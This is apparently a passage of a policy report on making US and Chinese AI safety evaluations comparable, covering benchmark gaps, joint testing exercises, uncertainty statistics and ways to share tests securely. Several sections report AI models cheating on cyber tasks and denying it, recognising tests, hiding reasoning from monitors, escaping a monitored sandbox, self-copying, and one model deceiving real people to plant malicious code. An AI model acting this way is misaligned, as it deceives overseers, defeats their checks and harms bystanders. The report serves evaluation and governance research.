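| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles (not public) | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language (not public) | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% (estimated from a partial sample) | 71% |

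DeepSeek's own figures put the model only about two months behind. The difference may arise because developers report the tests on which they do well, and because answers to public tests leak into training data and inflate the scores. Leaks can't explain the whole difference, however, because the hacking challenges come from a public platform and the gap there is just as wide. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results. But it capped the hacking and PortBench tasks at a million weighted tokens, and a different cap might have changed the gap.

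CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that another Beijing company, Z.ai, released that June. The model's overall ability matched that of an American model about six months older, and its cyber ability matched that of one about four months older. The cyber gap agrees fairly well with the British institute's estimate of four to seven months. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). However, none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it.

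UK AISI and CAISI used the same exploit benchmark in their joint test of Kimi K3. Its tasks use recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, which is running arbitrary code on the target, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. A separate CAISI report, published six days earlier, had given GLM-5.2 21.4% on this benchmark. The difference is small, but it shows that a score can change even when the benchmark's name and one of the testers stay the same.

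Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). A Concordia AI researcher believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). In September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

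Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but did not work on Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells the closed models that did better, so an independent laboratory should repeat the comparison.

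There is already some agreement across the blocs about GLM-5.3's abilities. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test of the model on 30 October. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (日本時事新聞, 2026). *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's own description of the model, also claims more than double the earlier model's results on exploitation benchmarks. The Japanese government and the Chinese company reached similar conclusions despite having different interests and no agreement to share methods.

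### Are the American tests fair?

Lutnick made the DeepSeek evaluation easy to criticize by introducing it as proof that "American AI dominates" and saying that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI is also part of the department that promotes American technology. If a Chinese ministry had published the same study with the countries reversed, few people in Washington would have accepted its findings without question.

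The comparison of safeguards has a technical weakness too. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, so its tests left out any extra filters on Z.ai's service. It tested the closed American models with their public filters switched on. CAISI acknowledges that tests through the Chinese companies' services might give different results, especially on safeguards. Its method is right for judging what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy, but it may understate the protection Z.ai's ordinary customers get.

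Outsiders also cannot fully check the work, because PortBench and the tests of hijacking and safeguards are private.

CAISI's results look more trustworthy than the politics around them. Before running the rest of its tests, CAISI reproduced the developers' own scores on some public ones, which would have exposed a badly configured model. It used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests because scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. It has also published findings that help Chinese companies, such as that DeepSeek V4 cost less than a similar American model on five of seven benchmarks. Because a propaganda office would have little reason to do any of this, a Chinese reader could reasonably accept the capability scores and ignore the press release.

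### Chinese tests of American models

The most substantial Chinese comparison of Chinese and American models accompanied Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework in July 2025. The laboratory tested the models in seven areas, and none crossed a red line. None crossed even the lower yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed it for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that models had crossed it for biological and chemical risks. The cyberattack results are now badly out of date because models from both countries have become far better at writing exploits.

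Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai drew more attention in December 2024, when they reported that two open-weight models could copy themselves. Meta's Llama succeeded in 50% of trials, and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, in 90%. The researchers had instructed the models to do this and given them suitable tools. Copying files in a prepared laboratory is also much easier than surviving on somebody else's network, so the experiment showed an ability that could contribute to loss of control, not loss of control itself. But the researchers applied the same test to American and Chinese models and published the results, including the higher self-copying rate for the Chinese one.

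No Chinese government body appears to have published an evaluation of a leading American model comparable to CAISI's work on DeepSeek. This is partly because the strongest American models are closed and their makers do not offer them in China. Beijing may also have unpublished results, as Washington probably does. American officials can cite a public record of Chinese models' weaknesses, while Chinese officials have no official equivalent for American models.

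### Where both sides meet

SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the only established forum covered here that writes testing methods with both Chinese and American standards bodies taking part. It publishes voluntary standards and does not score AI systems. If its Chinese counterpart, SAC/SC42, finishes its large-model benchmark, China could propose it to SC 42, where American delegates would be under orders to secure American dominance. The two sides could then fail to agree on a single standard, as countries did with colour television.

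The UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on what advanced AI can do and how to manage the risks. It collects other people's test results and runs no tests of its own. The report describes an advisory panel with nominees from the 30 countries invited to Britain's 2023 AI summit, including the United States and China, and from the UN, the OECD and the EU. The United States declined to back the second edition in February 2026.

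The UN's scientific panel on AI has a similar job. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, and its 40 experts, who include Americans and Chinese, serve as individuals and write a yearly summary for governments. The United States voted against appointing them. American scientists take part in both reviews without their government's backing, much as private American scientists stayed in IIASA after the Reagan administration withdrew.

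The Singapore Consensus sets out research priorities for assessing AI risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of them. More than 100 people, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions, agreed on these priorities at a meeting in Singapore in April 2025. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, an unofficial series of meetings that began in 2023, also produces only statements. At its Beijing meeting in March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their makers. Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework includes several of the same dangers. Such statements can suggest what to test, but they do not specify the prompts, token limits or scoring.

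China's World AI Cooperation Organization has not yet published a test or a scientific summary, as far as is known. Geopolitechs expected it to replace CnAISDA as China's main channel for AI safety work abroad. That would shift the work from a network of researchers to a body of governments, which would have more authority but probably less freedom to talk to CAISI. The United States is not a member, so the two sides do not meet there. In August, Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose a side and stay out of Beijing's framework. Such a rule would most affect countries that want to work with both sides, and a common test would need some of those countries as hosts. The new US–China dialogue has not published a test either.

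## Can two countries' AI tests be made comparable?

Allied laboratories have already made some AI tests comparable, with effort. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave one model the same school mathematics questions and got scores up to 6.5 points apart. They closed most of the gap by reading one another's code and transcripts. The United States and China could probably do the same for many tests of what a model can do. Tests of how a model behaves are harder to make comparable, because the newest models often detect that they are being tested.

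### Why a score is not like a length

An AI score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model completes, so it means little without the list of tasks. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that an open-weight model, Model E, solved about two-thirds of one set of hacking challenges, Intercode, and about a tenth of another, Cybench. Neither figure measures the model's hacking ability in general. The choice of challenges affected the score more than anything else the testers varied.

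Some settings matter for one model and not for another. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while a second model, Model F, hardly changed. (The detailed results show this clearly, although the closing summary swaps the two models.)

Faults in a test can lower a score. The instructions for one Intercode task listed a file to read as encrypt.txt when its name was encrypt.py, and this error caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of missing files, timeouts and similar faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. A more capable model might have worked around many of these faults.

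Cheating raises a model's test scores. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI checked five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks and that all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. A model may search for the answers online, disable a check that its program is failing, or open a solution file left in the test environment. A laboratory that reads its transcripts and removes such successes will report a lower score for the same model than one that doesn't.

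Test questions that leak into training data also raise scores, but it is hard to isolate by how much. Leaks explain at most part of the gap between DeepSeek's own figures for V4 Pro and CAISI's.

Translation can make a test harder or easier. Seah and colleagues tested whether models handled risky requests safely. One, called Model A, passed 57% of the tasks in English and 47% in Farsi. A weaker one, Model B, scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English on tasks involving sensitive information. The Canadian team that studied the Farsi results suspects that Model B's Farsi was too poor for it to follow the malicious instructions hidden in the tasks. If so, its safety score would fall as its Farsi improved.

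### Three exercises among allies

The international network of AI institutes has run three joint exercises, each more ambitious than the last. In the first, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the US company Meta, and their experts met every week to discuss the work (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

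The mathematics test was GSM8K, a public set of school word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples. Singapore still got 89.9%, against 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. When the institutes shared their code, they found that they had set different limits on answer length and that their software extracted the final answer differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

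On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, Britain scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7. This time the scores differed because the institutes had put different amounts of effort into elicitation, not because anyone had made a mistake, so there was no single correct score to converge on. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining detailed instructions, while the other two gave it basic ones. One way the institutes tried to reconcile the results was to report the spread of scores across different prompts.

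The Americans also tested the model's general knowledge in 14 languages. It did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But they gave the worked examples in English for every language, which may have lowered the other scores.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The network's members tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2. They prepared 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to defeat safeguards. Singapore ran the prompts and had another AI model grade the answers. People fluent in each language then reviewed them.

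The automatic grades looked fairly similar across languages, but the reviewers found errors in them, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The reviewers also found that, even with detailed instructions, people could judge answers in the same language differently, and they asked for more precise grading rules. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests, and Japan the Japanese ones, to see whether running the models on other systems changed the results. For the hacking tests, the members agreed on the prompts in advance, so they had much less to reconcile than in the first exercise.

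The third exercise tested AI agents, which use tools and take many steps to finish a task. It coincided with a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Nine of the network's ten members took part. The United States is not listed among them, although the hacking tests used CAISI's version of Cybench.

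Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, some had a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or file, and some were harmless but too vague to carry out safely. Depending on the language, Model A, a large closed model, passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, and Model B, a smaller open one, passed 14% to 35%.

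Two other models graded the same transcripts as human annotators, and their grades differed from the humans' in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language. If an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, the humans failed it for partly complying, while some automatic graders passed it because it had not finished. The automatic graders were usually more lenient than the humans, but in Mandarin both were stricter. An American and a Chinese institute using the same automatic grader, each in its own language, could therefore get errors in opposite directions.

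The humans also disagreed sometimes, for example about whether an agent may send a person's data to a doctor without removing the name. Even the English result for Model A is 57% in the Canadian team's analysis and 60% in the French team's. Leaving out eight answers that annotators could not classify would be enough to produce that gap.

Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking half, giving Models E and F ten attempts at each challenge. They first checked that their setups matched, then changed one setting at a time. Neither changing the prompt nor removing a single tool made a significant difference to the success rate. But Model F used 120 times as many tokens on Intercode without its tool for running Python programs, so laboratories that reported cost would have got very different results. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs, while Model E rarely gave up and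 often repeated the same unsuccessful plan.

### What the 2026 guide settles and leaves open

In July 2026, the network completed a best practice guide drawing on its members' experience. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the guide is for outside evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses.

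Much of the advice would help others repeat a test. NAAIMES tells evaluators to record the model version, the company hosting it, the exact version of the test code and every setting, and to keep full transcripts. It also tells them to run each task several times and report the uncertainty of the result. It describes it as best practice to preregister a test, which means writing down and approving the plan before starting.

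The advice on elicitation is that evaluators should explore a model's behaviour on two to five tasks, refine their prompts on another 70–80% of the tasks, and keep the remaining 20–30% hidden until the final run. Otherwise, a laboratory that spent a month tuning its prompts might score well only because it had fitted them to the test questions.

The guide mostly covers existing automated tests of ability written by others. It excludes tests of safeguards and of how a model tends to behave, as well as studies of how much a model helps a human do something harmful. It also doesn't cover how to interpret the results. UK AISI reported after the members met in Seoul that the network plans to work on agents next.

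The guide doesn't say what smaller institutes should drop when they can't follow all of it. France's institute suggests starting with the decision the test should inform, and running a light version first to see whether a full one is worthwhile. Singapore's institute has taken up another gap, how to test a complete product, including its filters and tools, instead of the model alone.

### Working out why two results differ

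Suppose institutes A and B each run the same model once on the same 200 tasks. A gets 62% and B gets 48%. Some of the difference could be chance, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, the standard uncertainty is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

This gives 3.43 points for A and 3.53 for B. Metrologists usually double such figures to cover about 95% of cases, which makes them 6.86 and 7.07. The *E* score that national laboratories use in key comparisons is then

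*E* = 14 / √(6.86² + 7.07²) = 14 / 9.85 ≈ 1.4

A score above 1 counts as a disagreement. If the two setups were equivalent, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 220 comparisons.

This calculation treats the two sets of results as independent, but the institutes used the same tasks, so they can compare them one by one. In this invented case, the results look like this:

| | B solves the task | B fails |
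|---|---|---|
| **A solves the task** | 90 | 34 |
| **A fails** | 6 | 70 |

A and B got the same result on 160 tasks, so only the other 40 can show which setup gets more out of the model. If the setups were equivalent, each should solve about half of those 40, but A solved 34 and B only 6. The paired analysis lowers the expanded uncertainty of the difference to 2 × √(40 − 28²/200) / 200, or about 6 points, and raises *E* to 2.3, which makes chance a much less likely explanation.

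More attempts per task would also help, but ten attempts at each of 200 tasks don't give 2,000 independent results, because all ten attempts at a task may fail for the same reason, such as a misnamed file.

Once the institutes know that the gap is real, they can look for its cause, starting with the cheapest checks:

1. They confirm that they ran the same version of the model and that each can roughly reproduce the developer's published scores. A large shortfall suggests that one of them has set the model up badly.
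2. Each institute grades the other's saved answers. Suppose A's software accepts 12 answers that B's had rejected because of their format. B's score rises from 48% to 54% without anyone running the model again.
3. They read the transcripts of the remaining tasks that only A solved. Suppose B's token limit cut off ten of them. B raises the limit, the model solves all ten, and B's score reaches 59%.
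4. They change any other settings that differ, such as the prompt, one at a time and then together, because two changes can have a larger effect in combination than separately.

The remaining 3-point difference could easily be chance. The institutes might be tempted to stop checking as soon as their scores agree, even if both scores still contain the same mistake. They can reduce that risk by choosing the checks in advance and completing all of them, regardless of whose score changes. They should also publish the original scores, since a ministry may want to know how much the first results differed.

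The value of *E* depends on what the ± figures mean, and the network did not define them in the 2024 exercise. After the corrections, the American mathematics score was 96.4 ± 0.5 and the British one 94.8 ± 0.6. These ± figures match one standard uncertainty for the benchmark's 1,319 questions, which makes *E* almost exactly 1, a borderline result. A reader who took them for 95% ranges would get an *E* of about 2 and conclude that the two institutes still clearly disagreed.

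Careful elicitation can also make a real disagreement harder to see. If the invented institutes kept a quarter of their 200 tasks for the final run, as the guide suggests, they would have 50 results each. The expanded uncertainty without pairing would double to almost 20 points, and a 14-point gap could no longer be distinguished from chance. NAAIMES says its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of tasks usually matters more. Laboratories that want precise comparisons therefore need large sets of tasks, and good new ones are expensive to write.

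### An open-weight model as a transfer standard

An open-weight model can serve as a transfer standard for AI laboratories, as Llama did in 2024. American and Chinese testers can confirm that they downloaded identical files by comparing checksums, short codes that change if any part of a file changes. If their scores then differ, they can rule out the weights as the cause and examine their test setups. Unlike the capacitors of the 1950s, the file does not drift with age, and both sides can keep a copy.

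The same model weights can behave differently on different computers. Storing the weights less precisely to save memory can weaken the model, as can errors in the software that runs it. NAAIMES warns that these problems are a particular risk for evaluators who host a model themselves, and that an overall score may not reveal them. Even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always choose the most likely next word, its answers can vary with how the computer groups requests. A useful transfer standard would therefore consist of the weights, recommended settings and a short set of trial questions with expected scores.

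The model also has to suit the test's difficulty. If it fails nearly everything, as Models E and F did on Cybench, or solves nearly everything, two very different setups can produce almost the same score. Testers would do best to use several models of different strengths and replace them as the tests get harder.

If B scores the open model 14 points lower than A does, the institutes cannot correct B's scores for every other model by adding 14 points, because the same test settings affect models differently. A high sampling temperature that spoils Model E's results would hardly affect Model F's. Similarly, the Nevada yield formula failed in Kazakhstan because the rock was different.

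Even if two laboratories get comparable results on an open model, their results on a closed one may not be comparable. A developer can update a closed model, or the filters around it, without changing its name, so the laboratories may be testing different systems. Good elicitation may also depend on advice that the developer gives only to testers it trusts.

Open models also trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. That gap is down from the six to ten months that UK AISI measured through most of 2025, but the newest dangerous abilities still tend to appear first in closed models. Kimi K3, for example, never reached the most serious stage of the browser-attack benchmark. Two laboratories that compared their setups using only that model would probably both record zero at that stage, and they wouldn't learn whether they could measure the ability in a stronger model.

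### When a model recognises the test

Even if two institutes get the same score, both could be wrong about what the model does outside the test. Comparing results can reveal an error that affects only one of them, but not one they share. Test awareness can cause a shared error, particularly in tests of honesty, obedience or restraint, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test gets the same good score everywhere.

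*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports UK AISI's latest findings on how well overseers can detect misbehaviour by advanced models. Many of the properties overseers rely on are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), summarises the main results. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

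Testers often check a model's written reasoning for signs that it knows it is being tested, but this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous limit was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A model might therefore recognise a test without leaving any sign of it in the text. NAAIMES warns evaluators not to treat a lack of such signs as proof that a model is unaware of the test.

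One result from the December study also shows how the same behaviour can produce two very different percentages. UK AISI told models to try to escape its weakest simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions. Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a version without safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

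Two institutes' prompts could easily differ by one sentence, which can be enough to change a model's behavioural score a great deal. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two of Anthropic's models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The older Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the sentence and 53% with it. peralice calls the result tentative because the experiment took only a couple of days and covered one artificial task.

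Test awareness has no common scale either. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found it in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic counted only cases where the model's internal activity linked awareness to a choice it made, while UK AISI's 96% includes any run in which the model considered whether it was being tested. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, which is the figure that anyone relying on the safety results most needs.

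Even well-informed testers can read the same results differently. UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in their tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been aware that they were being tested. Only better training would give much reassurance about models in everyday use.

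Models can also mistake reality for a test. During a UK AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code by deceiving real, uninvolved people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper reports similar behaviour in other companies' models and advises evaluators to treat harmful acts as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real. Two laboratories would have to agree on this before testing, because a laboratory that excused such acts would report the same model as much safer.

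Test awareness is a problem in both blocs. Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. A laboratory called Neo Research did the research, on models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin (2026) in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

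To limit the problem of models behaving differently when they recognise a test, a behavioural standard could require testers to run each task with and without an explicit statement that it is a test, and to publish both results. A large difference would be a strong warning, but a small one would be harder to interpret because the model might have recognised the test both times. For now, whichever country runs the test, a poor behavioural score is good evidence of a problem, but a good score is weak evidence of safety.

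### Would a standard freeze immature methods?

Testing methods are changing so quickly that a standard written today could soon do harm. In the hacking half of the 2025 exercise, Models E and F gained almost nothing from using more than a million tokens. A standard based on this result might have capped tests at 2.5 million tokens, the limit used in the exercise. A year later, UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 up to 100 million. Testers who followed the older standard would probably have missed much of what newer models could do.

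Safety problems can also force testers to change their methods. After Mythos 5 targeted real people, UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how the institute designs its tests. A model that can no longer search the web freely may score lower, so results from June and October may not be comparable even within one institute. A sensible standard would still have allowed UK AISI to change its setup.

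Laboratories can agree on procedures and reporting before they agree on the tests. A rule that every report must state the token limit remains useful however large the limit becomes. The same is true of rules about preregistration, keeping transcripts, holding back some tasks for the final run and regrading each other's answers. The Canadian institute argues for openness about method in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which supports this approach. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, also wants evaluation science and best practice to advance alongside longer-term standards.

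This reply is convincing for most tests of ability, but reporting rules can become outdated too. A form written before models could vary their reasoning effort would have no field for that setting, and an older one might also leave out test awareness. Even allies have not settled on a format. UK AISI recorded that network members and others who met in San Diego in December 2025 could not agree on how flexible a report template should be. The basic entries are less controversial. A short list of the model version, settings, number of tasks and attempts, scoring method and uncertainty would have spared the American, British and Singaporean institutes some of their investigative work in 2024, and later versions could add fields without making old reports useless.

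## What can rivals safely share about AI testing?

Rivals take almost no risk by agreeing on how to report a test, because knowing that a report should include the token limit, for example, doesn't help anyone build anything. The questions in a test of biological or hacking ability are far more sensitive. Software, scores and access to models are somewhere in between.

### Four areas and four risks

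Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of AI safety work against the four dangers they see in cooperating with a rival. The "other secrets" in the table lie outside AI, such as the weak points of a country's computer networks:

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Rival gains more | Other secrets exposed | Chance to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols (written procedures and best practice) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
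| Verification (checking claims about AI systems) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are the safest to share because they mostly contain what both sides already know. Verification is nearly as safe because the two sides can agree beforehand on what an inspector will learn. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. But an inspector in a data centre might still notice how its owner protects it.

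Sharing evaluations is riskier partly because it can reveal elicitation techniques, which draw out more of a model's abilities. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their models. A tester who shares a technique like that may improve the rival's models. Sharing computers is riskier still, since people can use them for training dangerous systems as well as for testing.

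These ratings are judgements about broad areas, and an evaluation standard falls into two of them. Agreeing on how to report a hacking test falls under protocols, while running the test together falls under evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues concede that countries and companies sometimes use standards to favour themselves, though they think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

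Rivals may agree on less about AI testing than the ratings in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) suggest. The paper compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and others, collected in April 2024. It found only moderate overlap on model evaluations and dangerous capabilities, and weak overlap on disclosing information. President Biden's executive order on AI addressed how much a model would add to what a weapon-maker could already find online. CAICT, a Chinese government think tank, listed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model that refused every question about chemicals would satisfy the Chinese approach, but an American tester would still want to know what it could do without its safeguards. The comparison is now dated, because China's 2025 safety framework covers weapons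 and loss of control, and President Trump has revoked Biden's order.

The World Internet Conference's more recent *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) goes further on joint testing. It comes from a group led by two Chinese researchers and one from the University of Cambridge. It recommends that countries first exchange methods and run joint evaluations, and later explore mutual recognition. Metrologists followed the same order with their capacitors and certificates. The group also wants countries to write test questions together, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the riskier kinds of joint work. However, the group was writing for all countries, not specifically for rivals, and it does not speak for any government.

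### From glossaries to model weights

The material that testers could share runs roughly from the least revealing to the most:

| Material | What a rival learns from it |
|---|---|
| Terminology | How the other side classifies risks |
| Statistical methods | Almost nothing, since textbooks cover them |
| Blank reporting templates | Which settings the other side thinks matter |
| General test software | How the other side runs its tests |
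| Questions on harmless subjects | The questions themselves, which developers can train on |
| Results | Where the other side's models are strong or weak |
| Questions on biological or cyber attacks | Expert knowledge that could help an attacker |
| Access to a closed model | What the model can do and, if the weights are included, how to copy it |

Much of the material in the first four rows is already public. Anyone can read the international network's guide to automated evaluation or download Inspect, the British institute's testing software. Bucknall and colleagues think such general tools probably reveal nothing sensitive. Additional software for drawing out a particular model's best performance could be sensitive, because it contains the elicitation techniques.

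More detailed test results reveal more. A single percentage reveals little about how a model succeeded, but someone with the full transcript of a successful attack could follow it to repeat the attack.

Test questions about biology and hacking are dangerous even if no model ever sees them. To score a test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon, experts have to write down the correct answers. Together, those answers could form a checked summary of knowledge that is otherwise scattered and mixed with errors. A hacking test may contain working attacks on real software. The choice of questions also shows what a government's experts know and fear. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a precise score gives a target to anyone trying to build a dangerous ability.

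Harmless questions are safer to share but soon lose their value. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. Later research found that leaks inflate scores more in larger models. A developer might prefer a low score on tests of dangerous abilities, and could train its model to fail or refuse leaked questions without removing the underlying ability. Testers can also give questions away by accident, because testing a closed model through its developer's ordinary service sends the developer the questions in readable form.

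### Fixing a hidden test in advance

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, a kind of fingerprint. The same file always gives the same string, a single changed comma gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file. A laboratory can use this to show that it did not alter a test after seeing the results:

1. It writes the questions, adds a long random number to the file so that nobody can confirm a guess at its contents, and publishes the hash.
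2. The two sides run the test.
3. The laboratory later shows the file to the other side or to a referee, who recalculates the hash. If the strings match, the questions have not changed since the first step.

Publishing a hash of the test questions in advance does not prove that the questions are fair or that the laboratory hadn't rehearsed. Suppose a laboratory draws 20 sets of 100 questions from a pool on which its model averages 50%, and tries the model on each set. The model would be expected to score about 59% on the best set by luck alone. The laboratory could then publish the hash of that set and run the official test honestly.

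Opening the file also exposes the questions, so each set can be used only once, and the two sides might never agree to open one about biological weapons. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) warns that a score on a test nobody else can see means nothing by itself. It suggests adding cryptographic proofs of specific facts about the hidden questions. Such proofs could show how many questions there are, but could hardly show whether the questions are good.

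*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing a test's questions along with hashes of the correct answers. A tester hashes the model's answer and checks whether the result matches the published hash. This keeps the answers to a biology test off the internet, but it leaves the questions visible and works only for short, exact answers. Short answers are also easier to guess, because a computer can try millions of possibilities unless the designers choose a deliberately slow hash. An attacker could also use a model to suggest answers and check them against the published hashes.

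### Testing at home or in a third country

The two sides could avoid exchanging dangerous test questions by each testing its own models. They would agree on a protocol and first run it on the same open-weight model to check that their setups gave similar scores. Each would then test its closed models and send the other a report.

A laboratory could share a report of its test results without sharing model weights, but readers could not tell whether it had tested its best model, tried hard or left out embarrassing runs. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty had the same weakness, because neither side could check the yields the other was supposed to report.

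Governments that don't trust each other's reports might trust an outsider. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that competing governments are unlikely to give each other deep access, and that independent auditors could act as intermediaries. Singapore is an obvious candidate to host the tests because it has led joint testing exercises and brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on research priorities. Each side would give the host its questions and access to a model. The host's staff would run the tests and release only the scores that both sides had agreed to publish.

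Both sides would then have to trust the host instead of each other. The host would hold secrets from both, making it an attractive target for spies, and it could not prove that its staff had not leaked them. It also could not be sure that the model it received was the one the developer used. Singapore's institute belongs to the network that China has not joined, so Beijing might not accept it as neutral. The two blocs do not appear to have run such a test.

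### A sealed computer

A secure enclave is a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory, so that even the company running the machine cannot read it. Trask and colleagues used one to test a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without showing Google the questions or giving the testers the weights. Their procedure works roughly like this:

1. One party starts the enclave. It can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
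2. The enclave produces a signed hash of the software it is running. Each party compares this with the software it expects, and sends nothing if the two differ.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the tester uploads the questions and the scoring code. Each may hide parts of its code from the other, but the hidden parts can use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
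4. Both parties approve the run. The enclave carries it out and releases only the agreed results.

An American research institute, AVERI, supplied questions that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of a benchmark called AILuminate. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model with its own private questions, but did not act as a host between rivals. The Google test was a considerable advance on a 2024 trial in which the British institute and Anthropic had used only an old public model and a sample of five questions.

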